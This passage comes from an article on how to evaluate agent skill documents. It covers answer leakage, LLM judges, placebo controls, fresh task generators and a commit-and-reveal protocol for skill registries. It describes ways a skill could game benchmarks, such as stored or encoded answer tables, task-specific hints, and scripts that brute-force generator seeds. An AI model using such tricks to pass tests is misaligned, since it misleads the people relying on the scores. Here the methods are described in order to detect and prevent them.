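Zhong and colleagues added a test that doesn't depend on recognising the leaked text. After rejecting skills that contain benchmark identifiers or private files, they test the rest of the library as follows:

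1. A fixed model receives the library and the task's instructions, but no data and no tools. It writes the best output it can, and the benchmark's normal grader marks it.
2. The same model attempts the task again with an empty library.
3. If the model passes only with the new library, the researchers treat this as a leak and do not score that version of the library.

The reasoning is that general advice on analysing brain scans can't supply the result for a particular scan. A model that has never seen the scan should therefore fail, however good the advice is.

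The run with an empty library is necessary because models sometimes answer correctly without any data. In another part of the same study, models classified 36 claims about Alzheimer's disease as supported, contradicted or undetermined. Without the data, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 59.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 40.7%. They may have remembered published findings or guessed from the wording. A pass without data therefore suggests that the skill leaks the answer only if the model fails when the skill is removed too.

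Here is how the test might work on an invented skill for checking invoices. The model sees the instructions but not the invoices.

| Task | Relevant line in the skill | Empty library | With the skill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the overcharge on invoice 20817 | "Invoice 20817 was overcharged by £412.60." | Fail | Pass | Leak found |
| Give the tax rate on invoice 20790 | "Check the rate against the official table." | Pass | Pass | No leak: the model guesses the usual rate |
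| Find the overcharge on invoice 20944 | "On invoice 20944, the error is in the freight charge." | Fail | Fail | Hint missed |
| List the mismatched lines in a workbook | "Always compare column F with column J." | Fail | Fail | Task-bound rule missed |

The hint about invoice 20944 doesn't give the amount, so the model still fails. But an agent that has the invoice can go straight to the freight charge, and its score will rise for a reason that doesn't carry over to other invoices. The column rule is also useless without the workbook, but it may produce the right answer once an agent has the file.

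The same problem can arise with *NIBench*'s own grading. On most tasks, the score is the share of scanned people whose results are correct, and the pass mark is half. Many tasks involve three people, so a skill that revealed one person's result would raise the score to one third at most. The test would miss this leak if it uses the same pass mark, but an agent could still gain up to 33 points of partial credit on that task.

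The test can also flag a skill that contains no leaked answers. If a task asks whether a payment exceeds a legal reporting limit and the instructions state the amount, a skill that correctly gives the limit may be all the model needs to pass. The model then passes only with the skill because the skill contains useful domain knowledge. A lucky guess can also cause a false alarm, which is a reason to repeat the test before rejecting a library.

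A weak model may also miss a clue that a stronger recipient would understand. Catching hints and rules tied to particular tasks requires testing the skill on tasks with different data. An answer table should fail on freshly generated tasks even if nobody spots it in the text.

### What a model judge can tell from the text

Piao and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-sol to judge finished skills without seeing the tasks or the test results. It gave each skill a mark from 1 to 5 on five questions, with different weights in the total:

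- Does the skill describe a reusable procedure, or does it hard-code details of particular tasks? (30%)
- Does it say when its rules apply? (20%)
- Can an agent act on the instructions? (20%)
- Does it prepare for failures without imposing harmful blanket rules? (20%)
- Is it short enough to follow without losing necessary detail? (10%)

The judge had to limit the first mark if a skill presented task identifiers, literal answers or fixed layouts as general rules. Most of the total score measures other qualities, so a low total does not necessarily mean that the judge found a leak.

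The researchers then compared every pair of finished skills on the same benchmark to see whether the one the judge preferred also had the higher test score. It did in 108 of 126 pairs, or 86%. Combining the reported totals with the published test scores gives this breakdown:

| Benchmarks | Judge's order correct | Judge's order wrong | Equal test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 13 | 7 | 1 |
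| The other five | 95 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 108 | 8 | 10 |

The spreadsheet result is weaker than it looks because six of the 13 correct pairs involve GSO's guide to writing skills, which had the highest judge and test scores. Among the six ordinary skills, the judge ordered seven pairs correctly and seven incorrectly, which is no better than chance.

On the other benchmarks, by contrast, the judge agreed with the test results more often than would be expected even of an excellent judge. The test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks, and many skills were just one or two tasks apart, so running the tests again could easily change their order. The comparison needs repeating with new skills before anyone relies on the 86% figure.

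Piao and colleagues describe this as agreement after the fact, not a prediction. The judge scored the skills after all the test runs had finished. The researchers had also read the skills and noticed that those that transferred badly often turned details of one task into general rules. The judge's questions directly cover this problem, so they may suit this set of skills particularly well. A real prediction would require fixing the questions and recording the judge's scores for a new set of skills before testing them.

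The 126 pairs are also not independent evidence. Each benchmark's seven texts make 21 pairs, so one badly judged text can affect six pairs. The two RBioBench benchmarks share the same skills.

Even a perfect ranking of skills wouldn't show whether any of them is worth installing, because the comparison leaves out the agent with no skill. On RBioBench Omics, none of the six ordinary skills beat having no skill, so a user who installed the best one would gain nothing.

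### Why single edits are harder to judge

The judge did worse when it had to predict the effect of a single edit. For each of 45 edits, it estimated the chance of fixing a validation task and the chance of breaking one. The researchers combined these into a score:

predicted benefit = chance of fixing a task − 2 × chance of breaking one

For example, an edit with a 40% chance of fixing a task and a 25% chance of breaking one scores 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, which predicts that it will do harm. The researchers compared these scores with the actual changes on the test tasks using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the edits in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.39 for the 21 spreadsheet edits and about zero for the 24 RBioBench edits. With only 21 edits, even 0.39 could be due to chance.

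Finished skills may be easier to compare than single edits because they differ in many ways and their results can be far apart. On the spreadsheet tasks, test scores ranged from 20% to 60%. A single edit changes only a few lines, and its effect depends on the surrounding text, the tasks and how the agent applies it. The effect may also be too small to distinguish from random variation. In the two RBioBench edits described earlier, the judge predicted that both the general file checks and the compulsory summary file would do harm, but only the summary file did.

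The contrast between the two results looks clearer than it is because they use different measures. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the rank correlation of 0.39 for single edits means that about 63% of pairs were in the right order. For finished spreadsheet skills, the judge correctly ordered 13 of the 20 pairs whose test scores differed, or 65%. The judge was therefore about equally unreliable with finished skills and single edits on spreadsheets, and the evidence for a difference comes from RBioBench.

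Piao and colleagues recommend ranking finished skills with a judge, which takes little compute, but keeping an edit only after running it. The spreadsheet results suggest that the finished skills should be run too.

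## Is it the skill's content that helps, or just the extra text?

The content clearly matters when a skill supplies information that the model lacks. In tests of this kind, the right skill raised scores from zero to 61% or more, while a placebo skill (a text of similar length and form whose content should not help with the task) added nothing. On work that models can already do, skills have often done no better than placebos, and sometimes both have lowered the score. Most of the gains described so far were measured against runs with no skill, which can't separate the effect of the content from that of the added text.

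### What a no-skill baseline leaves open

Adding a skill makes the prompt longer, places text written as a procedure next to the task, and indicates the kind of work through its title and headings. An invoice skill with no useful rules might still lead an agent to check its arithmetic, simply because it reads like careful instructions. The added text can also distract the agent from the task.

In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills and tools, Zhang (2026) points out that a comparison with and without a skill measures the effect of everything the skill adds, including the longer prompt and any extra computation. The comparison doesn't show which part was responsible. Tank and Nama found that a skill's description alone can change an answer.

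A third run, with a placebo, splits the lift into two parts:

lift = (score with placebo − score with no skill) + (score with skill − score with placebo)

A skill's lift is the effect of adding skill-like text plus the effect of the skill's content. Suppose an agent passes 40% of tasks with no skill, 46% with a placebo and 52% with the real skill. The lift is 12 points, but only 6 come from the content. If the scores are instead 40%, 35% and 40%, the lift is zero because the content adds 5 points, which only offsets the 5 lost to the longer prompt.

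### How to match a placebo

A placebo should resemble the real skill in everything except useful content. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested four data science skills and wrote a matching placebo for each, with instructions for setting up a shared office-supply station. Each placebo had the same kinds of section as the real skill (when to use it, steps, examples and reference notes) and the same marker lines around it in the prompt. Its length was within 1% of the real skill's (721 tokens against 725 for data preparation).

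The office-supply instructions are coherent. Random words of the same length would have been easier to produce, but they might confuse a model in a way that no real skill would. Huang still calls the text a control, not a harmless placebo, because even coherent instructions on another subject can change a model's behaviour.

For their study of web development, Yang and Fan used real skills as placebos. They replaced each skill with a public one for an unrelated technology, within 5% of its length in bytes. This splits the losses they found as follows, in percentage points:

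| Model | Total lift | Effect of added text | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

For Claude and Qwen, an irrelevant skill caused most or all of the drop in performance seen with the relevant one, so a shorter skill might help them. Qwen did slightly better with the relevant skill than with the irrelevant one, but not by enough to make up for the longer prompt. Irrelevant text barely changed the other two models' performance, which suggests that the advice itself hurt them. However, the effects of the content are all small.

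The placebo also has to reach the agent the same way as the skill. Huang and Yang and Fan put the text directly in the prompt. If an agent can choose which skills to open, it will probably leave an office-supply skill unread during a data task, so the comparison measures the effect of that choice as well as the effect of the text.

*Skill Following* (2026) deals with this by letting the agent search for a skill as usual and then changing the text the search returns. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, the estimated effect of searching was negative whether the agent received the normal skill, a random one, a corrupted one or filler. Badly written skills therefore can't fully explain the negative effect.

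But the estimate covers only tasks on which the agent decided to search, and Zhang explains why such comparisons can mislead. The agent decides during the run, so its decision may depend on the same chance events as the result. For example, it may search because it has made a mistake and is stuck. If a separate run without skills avoids that mistake, searching will look harmful even when it made no difference.

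### Generated skills for data science

Huang used 56 tasks, 14 in each of four areas. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrote one skill per area in a single session, and nobody edited the skills. Nine model configurations from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2024 or 2025, then answered each task in a single response, without tools. Huang ran each condition three times and counted a task as passed if at least two runs passed. The table gives the pass rates in percent.

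| Area | No skill | Full skill | Office-supply placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 97.6 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| Data extraction (SQL) | 88.9 | 91.3 | 89.7 |
| Data preparation | 57.1 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| Statistical analysis | 29.4 | 28.6 | 27.8 |
| All 56 tasks | 68.3 | 67.5 | 66.9 |

Overall, the generated skills did 0.6 points better than the placebo (95% confidence interval −2.2 to +3.4), and the placebo did 1.4 points worse than no skill (−3.4 to +0.6). Neither the content nor the extra text had a clear average effect. The skills did, however, lengthen the average prompt from 287 tokens to 1,293.

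An average effect near zero could hide a useful section if a harmful one cancels its benefit. Huang tested this with an ablation, deleting sections from the finished skills to see which ones mattered. The remaining text stayed identical because Huang didn't generate new skills. The procedure alone scored 67.5%, compared with 68.5% when worked examples were included and 67.3% when reference notes were included. None of these scores differs reliably from the score with no skill.

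Some content did cause errors. One task told the model to fill in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown", but the output followed the skill's reference notes, which recommended copying the previous row's value for numbers and writing "UNKNOWN" for text. Huang suggests that conflicts like this explain the losses in data preparation, but the placebo results make that doubtful as the main explanation. Across the nine configurations, 72 of 126 results in this area were passes with no skill, compared with 66 with the placebo and 64 with the full skill. The placebo's office-supply advice can't conflict with a rule about missing ages, yet it reduced passes by almost as much as the real skill. The two texts may have caused different failures for different reasons, but the totals give little sign that the skill's content did much extra harm.

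Adding a line to tell the model that the task takes priority over the skill didn't solve the problem either. It raised the data preparation score only from 50.8% to 51.6%, still below the score with no skill.

The tasks left limited room for a skill to make a difference. Without a skill, 28 of the 56 had pass rates above 80% and another 11 were below 30%. On the 17 in between, the full skills lowered the score by 2.6 points, with an interval from −11.1 to +5.2, so a modest benefit remains possible.

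The experiment also lacks a positive control, a condition that should succeed if the test works. Here that would be a skill written by an expert for these tasks. If such a skill had raised the score by 15 points, the failure of the generated skills would be evidence that they were poor. Without it, we can't tell whether they were poor or whether no text could have helped these models on these tasks. For statistical analysis, for example, the models may have needed a tool for running calculations more than advice.

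Yang and Fan ran their ablation on five pairs of skill and project for which the skill had already helped across models, by 5.1 points on average. Deleting the warnings about what to avoid lowered the score by 3.1 points, deleting the positive rules made no difference, and deleting the example code raised the score by 0.7. All three intervals include zero, though a separate test on individual tasks found a significant benefit from the warnings. When they left out Claude Sonnet 4, deleting any one of the three sections lowered the score by between 4.2 and 6.1 points, so the examples seem to have helped the other models and hurt Claude.

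Deleting a section also shortens the skill, which could help or harm by itself. As with the reduced set of skills in *EngramBench*, replacing the deleted part with unrelated text would make the comparison fairer.

### When the model lacks the information

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 216,938 skills and tests it on both work that models can already do and work for which they lack the necessary facts. The researchers gave four models ordinary programming and data-processing tasks under three conditions: with no skill, with three skills found in the library by keyword search, and with three irrelevant skills of matched length. They then built two sets of tasks that nobody could solve without particular information, and added a condition in which the model received the one skill containing it.

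| Model | Ordinary tasks: no skill (%) | Ordinary tasks: retrieved skills (%) | Ordinary tasks: placebo (%) | Invented conventions: right skill (%) | Research details: right skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 96 | 96 | 98 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 83 | 84 | 72 | 72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 93 | 91 | 91 | 100 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 99 | 61 |

On the ordinary tasks, the retrieved skills never beat the placebo. The only clear change was a loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, which attempted 1,979 tasks and passed 77 fewer with retrieved skills and 57 fewer with the placebo. Most of that loss therefore came from adding any text at all. These results are weaker evidence about good skills because the search covered only titles, so many of the retrieved skills may have been hardly more relevant than the placebos.

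The first special set has 260 small tasks, each using an invented convention such as a custom checksum or an unusual way of encoding numbers. Only the accompanying skill explains the convention. Each model attempted between 43 and 210 of these tasks. Every model scored 0% with no skill, with the placebo and with retrieved skills, but they scored 72% to 100% with the right skill.

Invented conventions are not in the library, so Sha and colleagues also wrote 18 tasks from real skills based on research papers. The answers are details of particular studies, such as the dose of a reagent or the number of participants. Again, every model scored 0% without the right skill. With it, the four models answered 50 of 72 correctly, or 69%. Keyword search scored 0% here too. The right skills were in the library, but the search returned unrelated ones, such as a guide to a machine-learning program.

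These experiments show that models can apply information they lack when a skill supplies it. A longer prompt or a reminder to be careful can't explain the rise from 0% to 69%, because the placebo would then have produced some of the same gain. But having the information is not always enough, since Haiku failed 28% of the invented-convention tasks even when it was given the rule.

These results are much weaker evidence about whether a skill can teach a procedure. The 0% score without the skill follows from the design, because nobody can guess an arbitrary checksum. In the research tasks, the skill contains the answer, and the model only has to find it and repeat it. The invented conventions are a little harder because the model has to apply a rule to new data, but each rule is short and complete. By contrast, an agent diagnosing a failed software build has to decide which advice applies, try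 it and react to the result. Sha and colleagues describe the research tasks as narrow fact recall, and their models gave a single response where an agent would take many steps.

An experiment in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing a procedure. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Both skills in a pair had the same intended scope, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks. Its success rate was 23.0% with no skill, 40.0% with the correct skills and 20.0% with the incorrect ones.

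The correct and incorrect skills dealt with the same subject, so neither the format nor a reminder of the subject explains the 20-point difference between their scores. Harm from the wrong rule accounts for only 3 of those points, since the incorrect skills scored 3 points below no skill. The other 17 points are the benefit of the correct skills, or about five tasks out of 30.

The value of each part of a skill also depends on what the model already knows. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), a model rewrote skills thirty times without feedback on results, and the agents' pass rate fell. The researchers then restored lost content in three versions: only what the model would not have written by itself, only the rest, or everything. The last version had the most text, so it served as a check on the effect of length. Restoring only what the model would not have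 written recovered much of the loss. The paper concludes that the value of an expert's skill lies largely in knowledge that the model does not supply by itself.

### Changing the name, the wording or the procedure

Another way to find out what matters is to change one feature of a skill and leave the others alone. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, did this with 300 logic problems and 12 models. Each problem gives a set of rules about imaginary creatures, for example that every numpus is a lorpusoid, and asks whether a conclusion is true. The skill, called Forward Chaining, explains how to work from the known facts towards the conclusion and apply each rule in one direction only. The researchers compared it with six altered versions or substitutes:

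- The paraphrased skill gives the same procedure in other words.
- The renamed skill has the same procedure under the name Contradiction Checking.
- The swapped skill keeps the name Forward Chaining but contains the procedure for checking contradictions.
- The misleading skill adds a false rule that allows the model to reason backwards.
- The irrelevant skill is a complete procedure for a different kind of problem.
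- In the last condition, the model receives no skill.

The table gives the score with no skill and the change with each version, in percentage points, for six of the models. R1-Distill-14B is a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | No skill (%) | Original | Paraphrased | Renamed | Swapped | Misleading | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29 | +52 | +56 | +50 | −1 | +50 | 0 |
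| GPT-5.4-nano | 39 | +49 | +47 | +43 | +7 | +46 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57 | +17 | +14 | +16 | +1 | +15 | +1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 68 | 0 | +4 | +1 | −4 | 0 | −10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | −5 | −3 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −19 | −1 |

For the three models that gained most, the benefit depended on the procedure. It remained when the skill had a new name and new wording, but nearly disappeared when a different procedure was given under the old name. This swapped version is a demanding control because its procedure, checking for contradictions, is also a sensible way to approach a logic problem. If the original skill had helped only by reminding the models to reason carefully, the swapped version would probably have helped too.

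GPT-5.4-mini gained almost as much from the misleading skill as from the original, presumably because it used the sound part of the procedure and mostly ignored the false rule. GPT-5-mini, which had solved every problem without help, lost 19 points. A control with deliberately wrong content can therefore give very different results depending on how literally a model follows it.

The largest gains come from an unusual set of true-or-false problems. Half the answers are true, so guessing would score about 50%, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 29%. The problems contain false trails that lead to the opposite answer if the model applies a rule backwards. The skill forbids this, so in effect it corrects one systematic mistake. On 283 competition mathematics problems without such false trails, every version of the skill changed the six tested models' scores by between −2 and +5 points.

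Fixed and broken tasks can cancel out, as in Tank and Nama's counts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the swapped skill fixed 42 logic problems and broke 46, so the net change was about 1 point even though nearly a third of the results changed. Almost any change to a prompt might alter some answers, so testing a second placebo or a slightly reworded prompt would show how many of these changes are due to the skill.

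One might hope to avoid all these extra runs by asking the agent whether the skill helped, or by reading its reasoning. Hu and colleagues tested both. Over 3,600 runs on the logic problems, the models claimed to have used the skill in 95% of cases. The answer differed from the answer without a skill in 34% of all runs, and in 32% of the runs where the model claimed to have used it, so the claim carried no information. Another model that read the reasoning and judged whether the skill had mattered did no better, at 31%. (An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the skill had no influence, since the model may have reached the same answer by another route.)

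### A placebo that helped

A placebo can fail as a control if its content also helps the model. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) tested a published skill for AP style, the rules that American newspapers use for dates, numbers, sums of money and similar details. The model received a reporter's notes and had to write a short news item, which passed only if every checked detail followed the style. The placebo was general advice on news writing, verification and corrections. It was about as long as the skill and contained none of the checked rules.

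The placebo raised both models' pass rates. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 9 of 44 items with it and 1 without it, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL passed 8 of 68 with it and none without it. The placebo also changed individual style choices. The style skill prefers "over" to "more than", and with the placebo Haiku used "over" in 12 of the 31 items that called for it. It also wrote sums of money in the required form in 10 of 26 items. Without the placebo, it did neither in any item. Nemotron's choices shifted in the same direction.

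Chettupalli and Dingari think the general advice led the models to apply newspaper conventions they had already learned. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the details well, because no sentence in the placebo could have taught the model to write "over". The sizes of the gains are less certain, because each test stopped as soon as the evidence was strong enough, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

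They conclude that a control meant to have no effect must come from an unrelated activity, as Huang's office-supply text did. A control that gives general advice on the same activity instead tests whether the skill's specific rules add anything to a reminder of the subject. The rules did add something for AP style. In one trial, Haiku passed 16 of 20 items with the published skill, 2 of 20 with the placebo and none with neither text.

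Comparing a skill only with a placebo on the same subject can make a useful skill look worthless. Suppose an agent passes 10% of tasks with no skill, and 30% with either the skill or a placebo that gives general advice on the subject. The skill's rules add nothing to the advice, but installing the skill still raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points. With an unrelated placebo, the agent would probably pass close to 10%, and comparing all four conditions would show that the gain came from reminding the agent of the subject.

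Related advice doesn't always help. In the same study, general advice on commit messages (the notes programmers attach to code changes) and on academic references brought no clear gain, and the swapped procedure in the logic experiment brought at most 7 points. Wrong advice can also help by accident. A deliberately incorrect mathematics skill seemed to raise Nemotron's score slightly by shortening answers that would otherwise have reached the token limit. The only way to know whether a control has no effect is to also compare it with using no skill.

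### What each control excludes

Each comparison supports a conclusion only if it comes out a certain way, so the table lists the result along with the control.

| Result | Explanation it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The skill beats no skill | The agent would have done as well anyway | Length, format, a reminder of the subject, or content |
| The skill beats an unrelated placebo of the same length and form | The gain comes from a longer prompt or the presence of a skill | A reminder of the subject |
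| The skill beats general advice on the same activity | The gain comes only from a reminder of the subject | Which of the specific rules matter |
| The skill beats a different procedure under the same name | The gain comes from the name | Harm done by the substitute, unless it also ran against no skill |
| A renamed or reworded skill does equally well | The gain depends on the name or exact wording | Length, format, or a reminder of the subject |
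| Replacing a section with unrelated text of equal length lowers the score | The section was unnecessary | Whether the section would help in another skill |
| An expert's skill helps, but a generated one doesn't | No skill could help on these tasks | What is wrong with the generated skill |

Comparing a skill with placebo documents cannot rule out that the skill leaks the answer. A skill that states the overcharge on invoice 20817 would beat both office-supply instructions and general advice on checking invoices, and it would work equally well if renamed or reworded. These results would correctly show that the skill's content helped, but only testing it on a different task can show whether it helps with anything else.

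## Can freshly generated hidden tasks expose memorisation?

Freshly generated tasks can expose stored answers. If the test tasks are generated after the skill is finished, the skill can't have been written from their solutions, and an answer key to older tasks will add little or nothing. In tests on two models, a skill with the answers to 300 old tasks gave no benefit on new ones, while skills that explained the relevant rules helped a great deal. New tasks are worse at exposing a rule that fits only one kind of task, because every task from the same generator may follow the same pattern.

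A generator is a program that turns a random number, called a seed, into a task and a verifier for it. For the invoice skill, it could create an order and a matching invoice, insert an overcharge and record the amount as the correct answer. A new seed gives new suppliers, prices and errors. A model also can't recall the answers from training, because the invoices are created afterwards.

Old and new tasks from the same generator are equally hard on average, which is difficult to ensure when editing tasks individually. For the variants in *Work2Skill*, GPT-5.6-sol helped revise the instructions and grading criteria, and people checked the results. GPT-5.5 without a skill document still completed more of the variants than of the originals.

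### The commit-and-reveal protocol

An author might still learn the tasks in advance, or an examiner might pick tasks that suit a particular skill. Chettupalli and Dingari designed a protocol against such cheating for skill registries, the public collections from which people install skills. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file or number. Any change to the input gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the input from the hash.

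1. The registry records the skill's hash in a log that allows additions but no changes.
2. The examiner draws a secret number and logs a hash of the secret together with the exam's rules. The rules include the version of the generator, when the exam stops, and which future release of a public random number service it will use.
3. When that release appears, the examiner hashes the secret together with the public number. The result is the seed.
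4. The generator turns the seed into a series of tasks.
5. The agent attempts each task with and without the skill, side by side in identical environments.
6. The examiner reveals the secret and publishes both sets of transcripts. Anyone can then regenerate the tasks, grade the outputs again and check the decision.

In symbols:

seed = hash(secret, public number)

task i = generator(seed, i)

The seed needs both the secret and the public number. The public number prevents an examiner from trying many secrets and keeping one that produces favourable tasks, while the secret keeps others from working out the tasks as soon as the public number appears.

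| Step | Cheating it prevents |
|---|---|
| Log the skill's hash first | The author adds answers once the tasks exist |
| Commit to the secret and the rules | The examiner changes either one after seeing the public number |
| Wait for the public number | The author or examiner works out the tasks in advance |
| Keep the secret until the end | The author works out the tasks during the exam |
| Run both conditions side by side | The skill gets credit for an improvement in the model |
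| Publish the log and transcripts | The examiner misreports grades or hides an abandoned exam |

Running both conditions side by side matters because the model may change between runs. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated exams that compared a useless skill with stored results from before a model update. Because the updated model was better, the skill passed 65% to 99% of the exams, depending on the statistical test.

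Tan and colleagues used a simpler version in *EngramBench*. They recorded hashes of the finished skills before the transfer tests and kept the hidden checks out of the agent's workspace. The hashes show that nobody changed the skills afterwards, but the skills' author could still have seen the tasks beforehand, because the tasks came from a fixed set.

### What a dishonest examiner could still do

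An examiner could leak the secret to the skill's author. The skill's text is fixed by then, but it could tell the agent to download a file from the author's website. Once the public number appears, the author could use the secret to work out the tasks and put the answers in that file. Chettupalli and Dingari suggest dividing control of the seed among several independent examiners, but they have not analysed how well this would work.

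The examiner could also fake the transcripts or run a different model from the one named. Recomputing the grades can confirm that the decision follows from the published records, but not that the records are genuine. If the registry chooses a generator to suit a skill it has already seen, the result can be misleading even if every later step is carried out honestly.

In one of the live studies, a build step run by mistake published the secret too early, nine seconds before the public number appeared. Chettupalli and Dingari disclosed the error and argue that it changed nothing, because they had already fixed the skills and the generator, no exam had started and the log was private. The exam still passed verification because their program doesn't check when the secret was published. A private log also gives outsiders weaker proof of the order of events than a public one would.

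### How much of the task space a stored table covers

A table of answers can still help if the generator can produce only a small number of different tasks. Chettupalli and Dingari therefore estimate a skill's coverage:

coverage = number of possible tasks whose answers are in the skill / number of possible tasks

Suppose a generator can produce 1,000 different invoices and a skill contains the answers to 50 of them, so the skill's coverage is 5%. The agent passes 40% of the tasks without the skill. When given the skill, it copies the stored answer whenever there is one and otherwise works as before.

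| Tasks | Passed without the skill | Passed with the skill | Lift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 stored tasks | 20 | 50 | +60 |
| 100 fresh tasks, on average | 40 | 43 | +3 |

About five of the 100 fresh tasks will be in the table, and the agent would have solved two of those anyway. In general:

lift from the table = coverage × (100 − score without the skill)

Here the table adds 0.05 × 60 = 3 points. If the generator could produce a million invoices, the same table would add only 0.003 points.

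A lift of 3 points is small but real, so a long enough exam could correctly show that the skill raises the score. The registry therefore checks coverage separately, by generating a random sample of tasks and searching the skill for their answers. In a sample of 200, it would find about ten answers, which again suggests a coverage of 5%.

Chettupalli and Dingari tested this search on artificial skills with hidden answer tables. Each table covered 5% of a space of 200 tasks, and the search flagged any skill with an estimated coverage above 1%. An exact text search found every plain table, but only 10% of those with spaces between the characters and none of the encoded ones. After the program removed separators and decoded two common encodings, it found every table.

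The search raised no false alarms on skills without tables, but the researchers had built those skills from templates, and real ones may be harder to classify. Short numbers such as status codes already matched a few answers by chance. The search would be of little use for tasks with answers like "yes" or "7".

### A skill that contains the solver

The search missed every skill that contained a copy of the generator's code, because such a skill can compute the answers instead of storing them. Chettupalli and Dingari list this as a threat that a registry can only partly detect, and they recommend reading the skill as well.

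Whether the copied code is memory or knowledge depends on what it does. Imagine three scripts that each find every overcharge in the generated invoices:

- One compares each invoice line with the matching order line and adds up the differences.
- Another reads only the last line, because the generator always puts the error there.
- A third tries every possible seed until it reproduces the invoice it was given, then reads off the recorded answer.

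The comparison script may be identical to the generator's own solver, but a good invoice skill should still contain it. It is domain knowledge as long as real invoices follow the same rules. The other two scripts depend on how the test was made and would fail on a real invoice. Trying every seed is also practical only when there are few possible seeds. It would take moments with 1,000, but the researchers' log tasks, described below, use 32-byte seeds, which have 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

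More tasks from the same generator can't distinguish between these scripts, since all three would keep scoring 100%. Invoices from a real company, or from a generator that someone else wrote, would reveal the differences.

### Live tests with two models

In November 2026, Chettupalli and Dingari ran the protocol with Claude Haiku 5.5 and with Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. A skill passes its exam once there is strong evidence that it helps, and fails once there is strong evidence that any benefit is below 5 percentage points. Each exam has at most 600 tasks.

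The first studies used two task generators. One produces server logs, and the task is to find which client caused the most server errors, and how many. The logs follow two invented conventions. The client's name is at the end of the line, and status 599 doesn't count as a server error. The other generator produces lists of orders, and the task is to calculate the revenue, but orders with a certain code are internal tests and don't count.

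For each generator, one skill explained the conventions and another gave wrong ones. The log study also included a planted leak, which was a skill containing general advice and the answers to 300 public example tasks. The table gives the number of tasks each exam needed and how many the model passed with and without the skill. The table also covers three skills published by other people, for which the researchers built more generators.

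| Tasks | Skill | Result on both models | Haiku: tasks | Haiku: passed with / without | Nemotron: tasks | Nemotron: passed with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Correct conventions | Passed | 28 | 28 / 0 | 29 | 29 / 1 |
| Server logs | Answers to 300 old tasks | Failed | 191 | 12 / 12 | 168 | 7 / 8 |
| Server logs | Wrong conventions | Failed | 150 | 9 / 11 | 111 | 0 / 5 |
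| Orders | Correct convention | Passed | 52 | 52 / 26 | 50 | 50 / 24 |
| Orders | Wrong rule | Failed | 26 | 1 / 10 | 18 | 0 / 10 |
| APA references | Published | Passed | 72 | 71 / 61 | 64 | 62 / 49 |
| AP news style | Published | Passed | 13 | 11 / 1 | 16 | 11 / 1 |
| Commit messages | Published | Passed | 11 | 11 / 1 | 12 | 11 / 1 |

The planted leak gave no benefit, as expected, because a table of 300 answers covers almost none of the 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds. This confirms that the exam used new tasks. The result doesn't test the coverage search. It also can't show whether the models would have used the stored answers, but testing the same skill on the 300 old tasks would.

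A skill can fail the exam without being proven harmful. The wrong rule for orders cut Haiku's passes from ten to one, but the exam stopped before the evidence met the protocol's standard for harm. On the log tasks, a skill could hardly lower Haiku's score, because Haiku solved only about 6% of them without one.

The published skills had to have rules that a program can check. The researchers also planned to use one with a moderate benefit, between 5 and 40 points in a trial with Haiku. Only the APA skill, for academic references, met that condition, and they tested the other two outside the plan. Each generator then tested the very rules that its skill explains. These results therefore show that real skills can pass the exam, not how often published skills help. (The placebo for AP style passed too, because its general advice really did raise the score.)

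The last study used a generator the researchers had not written, Google DeepMind's public mathematics dataset. They chose questions on prime numbers and on dividing large numbers because Haiku solved about half of them without help. Three published mathematics skills all lowered the pass rate, by 5.0 to 18.8 points with Haiku and 2.9 to 19.6 with Nemotron, and all failed within 161 tasks.

The only text with a positive lift was the deliberately wrong skill mentioned earlier, which raised Nemotron's score by 5.7 points. The evidence was still inconclusive after 600 tasks, so this skill did not pass either. No skill in these studies passed on a generator built by someone else.

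### OpenSkillEval and other generated tasks

Much professional work has no single correct answer for a program to check. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) generated 677 tasks of this kind, which involved making presentations, websites, posters, data visualisations and reports. For most categories, a language model started from real material, such as an existing website or a public dataset, and worked out what a user might have asked for. Another model call checked that the request was complete and fitted the material. Other models then graded the agents' work from 1 to 5.

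The researchers tested 30 public skills, chosen partly for their high download counts. In a sample of runs, agents opened the skill only about 48% of the time. Telling the agent to use the skill raised this to 94%, and the main comparison used that instruction throughout.

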